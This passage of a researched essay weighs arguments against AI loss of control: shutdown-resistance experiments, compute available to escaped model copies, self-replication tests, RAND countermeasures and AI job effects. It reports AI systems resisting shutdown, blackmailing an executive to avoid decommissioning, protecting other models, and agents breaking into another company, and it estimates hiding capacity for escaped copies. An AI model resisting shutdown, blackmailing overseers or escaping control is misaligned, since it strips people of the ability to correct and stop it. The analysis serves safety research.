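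Gemini's written reasoning often showed doubt about whether the shutdown was real. In 89% of the runs where it had received a warning but still failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. One of the researchers compared its position to that of someone in an escape room who hears that taking the key will end the game, and suspects a puzzle. A reader objected that a pupil who has been told to give up their pen if someone comes for it during a quiz would not normally hide the pen.

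BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small independent replication from December 2025. o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's code and an instruction to allow shutdown, compared with 23% in Palisade's larger test. It did not resist in any of another 100 runs with DeepMind's wording. Neither BlueDot nor DeepMind tested Grok 4, the model that had resisted most.

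Palisade replied that ambiguity couldn't be the whole explanation, since some resistance remained under its strictest wording. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified instructions and agreed that these worked less well than DeepMind's own. Palisade favours the explanation that reinforcement learning teaches some models to prioritise finishing a task over following instructions. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, attributes the behaviour to a drive to complete tasks rather than a survival drive, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*.

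The two sides therefore agree on more than the headlines about a "survival drive" suggested, but they differ over how reassuring this is. An AI that stays on to finish its task is doing what the argument for instrumental goals predicts, and the coffee robot has no survival drive either. One of the DeepMind researchers answers that developers can control the behaviour if a sentence in plain language reliably overrides it. That is a good answer for shutdown, which people already know to mention, but a weaker one for the other things an agent might do to finish a task, because somebody would have to foresee each of them or find a general instruction that covers them all.

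Conflicting instructions also can't explain every case. In an Anthropic study, models in a simulated company learned a compromising secret about an executive who they also learned was planning to decommission them. *The Law of Stop* reports that the leading models blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. Most models still did so when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a wish for self-preservation, poor reasoning and suspicion that the scenario was fake. The scenario made blackmail unusually easy, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

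Whether a model resists shutdown seems to depend a great deal on how strongly the prompt stresses its task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once it removed language emphasising the model's goal. Such language almost never appears in prompts businesses use. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, who say their prompts contained no such language, found that models sometimes prevented the shutdown of *another* model. It would be useful to know whether the same models, given the same prompts, would prevent their own shutdown.

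### Stop requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, October 2026) is closer to real use than Palisade's maths test. The study inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents at work, mostly on programming. The requests came at ten different points and in six versions, from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. With seven models and 150 tasks or sessions, this made 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

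With this check available, the agents failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another called Terminal-Bench, and 1.4% in sessions with real software developers. The researchers also ran tests in which the agents had no way to verify stop requests. In another experiment, they hid false stop requests in files the agents read, and the agents were supposed to carry on. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

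| Model | Failed to stop, request verifiable | Failed to stop, request not verifiable | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

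Fable 5's results show why a single rate of "resistance" can mislead. It ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests to stop that it couldn't verify, but it also ignored all but one of the false ones. An attacker can easily disable an agent that stops in response to any text containing such a request. Gemini stopped for most of the false requests, so its low failure rate on genuine ones partly reflects a tendency to stop whether or not a request is genuine. Signed requests greatly reduce the conflict between obeying genuine requests and ignoring false ones, and companies could introduce them now.

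In slightly under 1% of the tests on developers' sessions, the agent verified that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. Some agents said they wanted to finish or submit their work. Kimi treated one order to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Other failures were closer to clerical errors, in which an agent agreed to stop but chose the response for postponing.

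In most failures on the programming tasks, the agent kept working, which is much less serious than sabotaging a shutdown. An operator can still forcibly shut down an agent that ignores a request to stop. Biyani and colleagues measured willingness to stop, and their results don't show that any of these agents would have resisted a forced shutdown.

### What the tests say about future systems

Thorstad thinks we can learn very little about catastrophe from Palisade's results. The models faced no choice that could cause serious harm, the study used a single task, most of the resistance to clear instructions came from Grok 4, and DeepMind's wording removed the resistance in the models it was tried on. The point about harm is the strongest. A model that resists shutdown to finish some sums might still stop if it understood that people would die otherwise. The robot trials and *ShutdownMod* have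 since somewhat weakened the point about a single task. The fact that most of the resistance came from Grok 4 is also less reassuring than Thorstad suggests, because the loss-of-control argument needs only one sufficiently capable system that people can't stop, and less cautious companies build AI systems too.

A perfect score does not rule out rare resistance. If a model complies in all of 1,000 independent runs, it could still resist as often as about 0.3% of the time (3 divided by the number of runs, at 95% confidence). For BlueDot's 100 runs, the limit is about 3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a company that stopped a million agents would meet resistance from 3,000 of them. This would hardly matter if those agents were as easy to stop by force as today's, but it would matter a great deal if one agent's successful resistance were enough to cause a catastrophe.

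The instructions work for now because models prioritize following them over finishing the task. Whether this lasts depends on training. Ladish worries that companies are moving towards much longer tasks, and possibly towards training in which agents compete and deception is rewarded. Thornley's result about patience gives a theoretical reason for the same worry, because an agent trained to value distant results has more to lose from a shutdown. But developers can also include shutdown requests in training and reward compliance. Grok 4.6 almost always stopped for verifiable requests, which is encouraging given its predecessor's record, although the two tests are too different to measure an improvement.

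To resist being switched off, an AI needs the means as well as a motive. Palisade's models could interfere with the shutdown because they had access to the computer that would carry it out. A switch that cuts power to a data centre from outside is much harder for software to reach. To get around it, an AI would have to deceive or persuade the people in charge of the switch, or have a copy running elsewhere. None of these experiments measured whether an AI could do any of this.

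### Better evidence

Researchers could easily repeat Palisade's original test on the leading models of late 2026, because its code is public. They should also test the same models with DeepMind's wording in both the user's message and the system prompt. If resistance disappeared everywhere, including in models whose developers had never seen the test, ambiguity would be a good explanation of the 2025 results. If the most capable models resisted more than weaker ones under the same clear instructions, Palisade's explanation would be more plausible.

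Data from real deployments would provide stronger evidence. Companies often stop agents, to save money or because a user has changed their mind, and could publish how often agents fail to comply with a verified request to stop. They should separate agents that just carried on working from those that tried to prevent the shutdown, and report the results by length of task. If the rate of active resistance were below one in a million and stayed there as tasks grew from hours to months, that would strongly support the claim that AI will let people switch it off. Even a few confirmed cases of an agent secretly working to stay on would be strong evidence against the claim, provided the order was genuine and the agent understood it and had no conflicting instruction.

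Test results may become less informative as models improve. An AI that intended to resist a real shutdown would have a reason to comply in tests, since its developers would retrain it if it failed. Tests built from real developers' sessions help, because Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise them as tests. Researchers could also look inside a model for signs that it distinguishes a test from a real shutdown, then check whether altering those signs changes its behaviour. If a model complied only when it believed it was being tested, its perfect record would not be evidence that it would accept a real shutdown.

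## "Computing power is too centralised for an AI to escape"

An off switch works only on the machines it controls, so it would be of little use if a dangerous AI had a copy running elsewhere. Many people think an AI that left its developer's computers would have nowhere else to run, because the leading models run in enormous data centres and a few companies own most of the chips inside them. The rebuttal would still work if some copies escaped, provided they were few, slow and easy to find, because a handful of companies could then cut them off.

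This version of the rebuttal denies premise 3 of the loss-of-control argument, that an AI could gain the means to act on its goals. It also casts doubt on premise 4, that people fail to stop the AI. It is largely correct about who owns computing power. But it wrongly assumes that every copy of a model needs the hardware used to train it, and it also assumes that an AI has to leave its data centre to do serious harm.

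### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Because AI chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents", based on how many calculations each can do per second compared with Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3.

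OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned or rented it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
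| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the five developers were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, and perhaps 16 million of those were already running. That puts the five developers' share of running chips at about 38%. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running and the share was about half. Either way, a lot of AI computing happens outside the companies that people worry about most.

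The biggest sites are as large as the rebuttal suggests. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, as the largest in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Any of these site estimates could easily be off by a third. Microsoft plans to expand a site in Wisconsin to more than 2,200 megawatts by 2028.

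Although AI chips have few owners, they are spread across a great many buildings, and no single site holds much of the world's total. The largest in late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is less than 4% of what manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of global AI computing power in September. More than half is therefore at sites that Epoch has not mapped, even with satellite images and building permits, partly because it concentrates on the largest sites.

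The company that owns a chip also doesn't always decide what runs on it. About half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes renting chips to outside customers. A cloud company can cut a customer off, but it first has to identify which customer's account the escaped AI is using.

### The memory one copy needs

Very few organisations have the tens of thousands of chips that it takes to train a leading model. One copy of the finished model mainly needs enough fast memory to hold its weights, also called parameters:

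memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Several current AI chips have 192 GB each, and a standard server holds eight of them, or 1,536 GB, so the model fits in one server with 536 GB left for the text it is working on. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a university or medium-sized company can afford.

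A trillion parameters is a realistic figure. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to download in 2025, has about that many. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their size, and some may be considerably larger. Engineers can halve the memory a model needs by storing each parameter in half a byte instead of a whole one, usually with a small loss of quality. Companies often spread a model over many more chips than it needs because this lets them serve more customers at lower cost, but a single copy can run without that efficiency.

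A rough estimate of how many copies could run outside the largest firms is

possible copies = chips outside those firms ÷ chips per copy.

The five largest owners had 71% of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents of computing power, which leaves about 4.6 million. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so at one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 of them, or 16 in practice, since they come in servers of eight. The remaining computing power could therefore hold about 290,000 copies. The table repeats the calculation for other model sizes.

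| Parameters | Memory for the weights | H100-equivalents per copy | Possible copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 100 GB | 2 | 2.3 million |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 16 | 290,000 |
| 10 trillion | 10,000 GB | 160 | 29,000 |
| 100 trillion | 100,000 GB | 1,600 | 2,900 |

These estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. H100-equivalents measure speed, not memory, and Epoch AI cautions that the conversion is most accurate for training. The error is probably not large here, since a TPUv7 has 192 GB of memory and counts as 2.3 H100s, or 83 GB per H100-equivalent, close to the 80 GB used in the calculation. The stock of chips has also grown since the end of 2025. It had tripled in the year before that, and Epoch expected similar growth in 2026. Epoch's figures leave out chips smuggled into China.

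The 290,000 is still an upper limit. The 4.6 million H100-equivalents include chips owned by other large companies, such as SpaceX, the cloud company CoreWeave and China's internet firms. Chips also have to exchange data very quickly to run one model together, so sixteen H100s in sixteen different offices aren't a usable host. Most of the chips are also busy. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for running models seemed to be growing much faster than capacity, and that the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year. An owner who could sell every hour of a server's time has a good reason to notice when it is being used for something else.

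If only one in a thousand of these places could host a copy without anybody noticing, that would still allow 290 copies. The claim that a leading model has nowhere else to run is false by a wide margin, unless the model is far larger than anyone has suggested.

### How many copies a dangerous project would need

One copy of a model can serve several agents at once. The agents share its weights, but each needs some memory for its own task. If each takes 25 GB, the 536 GB left over in the example server has room for 21 agents. The roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July incident would fit on about 60 servers, or about 1,100 H100-equivalents, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the world's working total.

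The speed of each copy matters as well as the number of copies. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writes more than 2,000 words a minute, far faster than anyone can type. At one token a second, it writes about 45 words a minute, roughly as fast as an ordinary typist. A plan that depends on acting before people respond becomes much harder at that speed. Copies on old or overloaded hardware would run closer to the slower speed.

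How much computing power an escaped AI would need depends on the task. The July agents used the equivalent of perhaps 60 servers to break into another company. Someone who wanted advice on making a biological weapon might need only one copy of an AI, because the slow part would be the laboratory work. Outcompeting the leading AI companies would take far more, since OpenAI alone was using about 1,600 times as much computing power as those 60 servers provide.

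A small group of escaped copies would also lack the computing power to train a better successor. Epoch notes that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of GPT-4-scale models at once, which implies that each needs roughly 20,000 to 40,000. The 290 hidden copies would have about 4,600 between them, scattered over many buildings. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so a better successor would probably need more computing power than it did.

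Centralisation limits what escaped copies of a model could become, even though it doesn't keep the model in one place. The copies could not easily improve themselves by training, they would be easier to notice the more chips they used, and AI companies could use far more copies of equally capable models against them. This is a substantial point in the rebuttal's favour, but it is weaker if the companies' copies have the same faults as the escaped ones, which is likely when they are copies of the same model.

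### Models that already run everywhere

Many people already run strong models outside the biggest firms. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a suitable computer, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the July attack with GLM-5.2. The model's developer cannot turn off other people's copies.

These models are only months behind the leaders. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the index's longer-run pace of 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months, so the four-month figure seems to reflect unusually fast progress among the leading models. Other measures show similar lags. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months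 in hacking and other cyber abilities, and the lag was about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture.

If a closed model became dangerous in January and these lags held, an open-weight model could match it by the summer. This could happen without the closed model escaping, however carefully the first company had guarded its weights. The lag would still give governments and security teams several months with the stronger model before everyone had an equivalent, and developers might decide during that time not to publish theirs. Companies don't have to release their models' weights, so the lag could grow suddenly.

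Sceptics can point out that open-weight models have spread around the world without causing a catastrophe. That is decent evidence about what those models can do, but it doesn't support the claim that centralised computing keeps us safe, because if the world is still safe when strong models are everywhere, the reason must be something other than centralisation.

### Tests of self-replication

An AI that had somewhere to run would still need to be able to copy itself there. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models on simplified versions of the tasks this involves. The best success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

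On RepliBench, the institute's set of such tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but were less consistent on others, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the laboratory, models that displayed abilities relevant to loss of control usually failed in basic ways or got caught. A real loss of control would also require them to combine several of these abilities over a long period, which the report judged beyond the systems of early 2026. A 60% success rate on separate, simplified tasks is therefore a poor guide to the chance of completing the whole sequence.

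Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for eight properties relevant to loss of control, and autonomous replication was the only one for which they called the evidence "speculative". They had found two studies, one giving weak evidence for the ability and the other weak evidence against it.

Newer evidence points towards AI models being able to self-replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports that they can hack and copy themselves without human help, and warns that each generation brings self-replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware. It also separates two dangers that discussions of "escape" tend to merge: people could deliberately release a self-copying agent, or an agent could start copying itself on its own initiative. The lack of spontaneous attempts is reassuring only about the second danger, because a person who wanted to release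 such an agent would tell it to copy itself.

### RAND's three last resorts

People sometimes say that if an AI did spread to computers all over the world, governments could shut down the internet or, as in some films, set off an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer (2025) examined both ideas, along with the use of specialised AI, for the research organisation RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Vermeer chose these three options because they might work worldwide and the United States could conceivably use them at short notice without waiting for other countries.

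Nuclear weapons exploded in space would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. But each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. People would then lack the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might respond in kind.

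Vermeer considered three ways of shutting down the internet:

- **Stopping the routing of traffic between networks.** The US would need control of nearly all the large networks that form the internet's backbone, and most of these are probably based abroad.
- **Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.** This looks more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the US. But many other computers keep temporary copies of the directory, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
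- **Physically disconnecting cables and exchange points.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks, too many to disconnect in any useful time.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. It would not delete any copies, and people would have to track them down without the internet. The shutdown would also seriously disrupt payments, emergency services and much of industry.

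The specialised AI comes in two versions. One, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the rogue AI had less. The other would hunt for the rogue AI and remove it. Either would do less collateral damage than a nuclear explosion, but both are speculative. They might fail against a sophisticated rogue AI, and a program designed to spread everywhere could itself get out of control.

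Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, and that preventing the situation matters most. This is a problem for anyone whose backup plan is to shut down the internet, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that computing is too centralised. The study assumes an AI that has spread worldwide, or soon will, and can survive without human maintenance, so it doesn't test whether an AI could get that far. It also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer expects to work better wherever the targets are known. Someone who thinks an AI would be confined to a few large sites can accept all of Vermeer's findings and still expect local measures to work.

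*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise in which participants played members of the US National Security Council. They first advised the president on a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computers around the world.

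Participants in Smith and colleagues' scenario wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that if it was an AI, it had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They asked for faster ways to analyse AI systems, backups for critical infrastructure, and a plan written before any crisis. The scenario assumed that the AI had spread, so their pessimism is not evidence that one could spread that far. The difficulty of working out who was responsible is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how widely the AI has spread. Hugging Face had the same difficulty in July with a single company's agents.

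### Harm from inside the data centre

The rebuttal depends on the unstated assumption that an AI must leave its data centre to do harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the models apparently stayed on OpenAI's hardware, which contradicts that assumption.

An AI may even gain by staying on its developer's servers, where the hardware is better than anything an escaped copy is likely to find. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper on AI systems that do AI research, warns that such systems could set up an unauthorised deployment there, and adds that a rogue employee could be behind it as easily as a misaligned agent. At 16 H100-equivalents per copy, 1% of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025 would run almost 1,100 copies of a trillion-parameter model, nearly four times the 290 hidden copies in the earlier example.

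For its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments inside the companies, but could not have made them very robust against an active effort to shut them down. The podcaster Wiblin attributes the motive to training that rewards models for solving problems aggressively, by whatever means they can find. The finding supports part of the rebuttal, since a company that controls the hardware could have removed a rogue deployment once it was found. But centralised hardware doesn't guarantee that the company would have found it.

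Some kinds of loss of control don't involve hiding. When people passively cede control to an AI, it runs where its owners put it, with their permission and at their expense. Concentrated computing power does nothing to prevent this. The concentration could make matters worse if a few companies' models made most of the decisions, because a single fault would affect a large part of the economy.

Centralisation still makes a known danger easier to deal with. If a government identified a dangerous closed model and decided to act in time, it could tell a few companies which sites to switch off. It would not know whom to contact about an open-weight model.

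### Hardware needs and chip supply

The share of chips outside the largest firms is a poor guide to how many copies of an AI could run there, because the total keeps growing. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the share outside the five largest owners fell from 37% to 29%, while the world's total at least tripled. The amount outside those five therefore more than doubled (3 × 29 ÷ 37 is about 2.35), even as computing became more centralised.

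The number of copies of a leading model that could run outside the large firms falls only if the hardware each copy needs grows faster than the supply of chips there. If that supply doubled every year, the hardware needed per copy would have to more than double every year. The 4.6 million H100-equivalents outside the five largest owners would be enough for about 100 copies even if each needed 46,000. That is nearly half of what SpaceX's Colossus 1 had in September 2024, when it was the largest AI data centre in the world.

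Concentration could also increase much faster than it has so far. OpenAI and Anthropic were probably using 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that if their combined share started at 20% and their computing power grew a third faster than the world's, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch offers this as a simple illustration, not a forecast. If it came true while total growth slowed, escaped copies would have much less computing power to run on. But a misaligned AI inside either company would have a larger share of the world's computing power within reach.

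The rebuttal would be stronger if each copy of a new leading model needed a whole hall of chips, with no slower or compressed version that could fit on a few servers. It would also be stronger if the lag of open-weight models grew from months to years. Cloud companies could also invite outside testers to run a harmless stand-in for an escaped model on rented machines, without warning the staff who look for such things. If the companies regularly found it within hours, that would support the claim that escaped copies would be easy to find.

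The rebuttal would be much weaker if a model as capable as today's best models ran well on a single desktop computer, or if an AI were confirmed to have run for weeks on hardware without the owner's knowledge.

Testing the assumption that an AI has to leave its developer's hardware to be dangerous requires a different kind of evidence. Companies could publish every case in which an agent acted on outside computers without permission, and state where the model itself was running. If the model was nearly always on the developer's hardware, counting the places an AI could escape to would be a poor way to judge the danger.

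## "Jobs will not vanish"

An AI can take over people's work without leaving its owner's data centre. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and those who disagree often reply that jobs will not vanish. They may mean that unemployment won't rise sharply, that wages won't fall, or that AI isn't dangerous.

AI could be dangerous even if it never raised unemployment or lowered pay. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they didn't need to replace any workers to do it.

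High employment doesn't guarantee good wages. English handloom weavers kept working for decades after the power loom arrived, but in the early nineteenth century their weekly earnings fell by more than half.

Automation could still contribute to catastrophe indirectly. If companies and governments no longer need people's labour, people may lose the bargaining power that makes those institutions take their interests into account. How much bargaining power people could lose depends on what human work will be worth.

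### Why economists expect work to last

Economists use the term "lump-of-labour fallacy" for the mistaken assumption that the amount of work is fixed, so that every hour a machine works is taken from a person. Suppose AI halves the hours accountants need for an audit, and competition then halves the price. If customers buy three times as many audits at the lower price, accountants' total hours rise by 50% (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). If customers buy only 20% more, accountants' hours fall by 40% (1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6). Automation can therefore increase or reduce employment in an occupation. Customers who save money on audits also spend it on other things, which creates work elsewhere.

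History supports this reasoning. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Those who left farming, and their descendants, went to work in factories, offices and hospitals, often in jobs that nobody in 1900 could have named, such as software development. Our inability to name the jobs of 2050 is therefore weak evidence that there won't be any.

The record is less reassuring about machines that can learn new jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that people stayed employed and real wages rose through earlier waves of technology because human ability is general. A tractor could replace a ploughman but couldn't do the office job his daughter took. AI might be able to do both, and the best agent already matches or beats human freelancers on about two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If AI learned new tasks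 as fast as people did, new tasks would not necessarily create work for people.

### What comparative advantage does to wages

The argument from comparative advantage is meant to work even if AI is better than people at everything. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than other producers do. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 50 units of care or 500 units of design, while a person can produce 2 units of care or 1 unit of design. Each unit of care the AI produces means 10 fewer units of design, while each unit the person produces means only half a unit less. As long as AI time is scarce, it makes sense to use the AI for design and let the person provide care.

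This is correct, and it shows why people need not be idle in a world of superior machines. But it doesn't show what they will earn. If customers see no difference between the two kinds of care, they won't pay a person more per unit than they would pay for the AI's. This puts a ceiling on the person's hourly wage:

highest wage = (person's output per hour ÷ AI's output per hour) × cost of an AI-hour.

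In this example, the person's wage can't exceed 4% (2 ÷ 50) of the cost of an AI-hour. If a unit of design sells for $1, an AI-hour costs $500, because that is what the AI could earn by designing, and the wage limit is $20. If companies build so many chips that design becomes cheap and an AI-hour costs $1, the limit falls to 4 cents.

| Cost of an AI-hour | Cost of one unit of care from the AI | Highest hourly wage for human care |
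|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10 | $20 |
| $375 | $7.50 | $15 |
| $1 | 2 cents | 4 cents |

The person has a comparative advantage in care in every row. Work is available at 4 cents an hour just as it is at $20, but nobody could live on 4 cents an hour. In practice, most of the work at that wage would disappear, because minimum wage laws forbid such low pay and a day's earnings would not cover the bus fare.

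The ceiling also falls as AI gets better. If an AI-hour still costs $500 but produces 500 units of care instead of 50, the most a person can earn falls to $2. Scarce AI time keeps the ceiling up for now, but companies are building more data centres, which should eventually make AI time cheaper.

A low wage is less terrible than it sounds if everything else becomes cheap too. In the last row, 4 cents still buys two units of care, as much as $20 buys in the first. The danger is that workers may be unable to afford things that AI can't make more plentiful, above all land, or that AI also needs, such as energy. If the owners of data centres could pay far more than a carer for a plot of land, the carer could struggle to pay rent even though care was cheap.

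### The comparison with horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, but it did not keep most of them in work. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s, but about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries lowered the price of pulling things until most horses' work was worth less than their feed and stabling, even though the horses were as strong as before. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that human workers might be displaced in the same way.

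People have options that horses lacked. They can learn new occupations, though this helps less if AI learns them too. They can also own shares and land, so a person could live well without a wage in an economy that AI had made rich. But many people own little besides their ability to work. They would need the government to tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds, a policy that people can vote for.

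The best reason to expect well-paid human work is that customers sometimes want a person to do it. Spectators still pay to watch human chess players although a phone could beat them, and many people will want a human priest, nanny or judge. The wage ceiling doesn't apply to such work, because the customer doesn't regard the AI's service as a substitute.

Demand for services that customers insist on getting from people could support a lot of income. Suppose wages now make up 60% of national income, and AI eventually does everything except those services. If they make up 20% of a national income ten times as large, total wages have more than tripled (0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.6). If they make up only 2%, total wages have fallen by two-thirds. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, because a preference for human service may weaken when the alternative is nearly free or faster,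 as it did for most bank customers once machines were quicker than clerks.

Unless human service becomes a very large business, the claim that "jobs will not vanish" tacitly assumes that AI will stay expensive or will stay unable to do some of the work people do. If AI can do nine-tenths of a job, the remaining tenth may become more valuable because the rest depends on it, but the worker has nothing left to be paid for once AI can do the whole job cheaply.

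### American employment in late 2026

Both halves of that assumption still hold, and there is no mass unemployment. US unemployment fell from 4.1% in October to 4.0% in November (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But the number of jobs fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000. The monthly job count has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so the fall itself means little, though revisions also took 78,000 jobs off the totals for September and October.

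The low unemployment rate is less impressive than it looks because it leaves out people who aren't looking for work. About 178,000 people left the labour force in November, and it shrank by a million over the year. Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because he thought employers had nearly run out of people to hire. If he is right, hiring stalled because there were too few workers, which is the opposite of what people fear from AI.

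Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. Building data centres has also created work, and Goldman puts construction jobs in the trades and areas exposed to it 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022.

The two numbers measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The first includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI, so it leaves out hires that companies decided not to make and jobs they eliminated when someone left. It may also include layoffs caused by poor sales that companies preferred to blame on AI. The second is an estimate of how far employment exceeds a trend, and many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

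AI's effect on American jobs has been small so far. Layoffs attributed to AI average about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. In June, Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI, or less than 0.1% of American jobs over a year. The layoffs haven't risen steadily either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May but only 1,265 in October.

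These figures describe an economy that isn't in recession and where, according to the Census Bureau, only a quarter of workplaces use AI. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and he finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers because of automation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Low unemployment during an expansion is therefore weaker evidence for the rebuttal than it would be if companies replaced workers as soon as they could.

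### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most carefully argued evidence of an effect on jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms present throughout the study. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, then divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

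They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

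Employment of young people fell mostly because companies hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the gap as an estimate of AI's effect.

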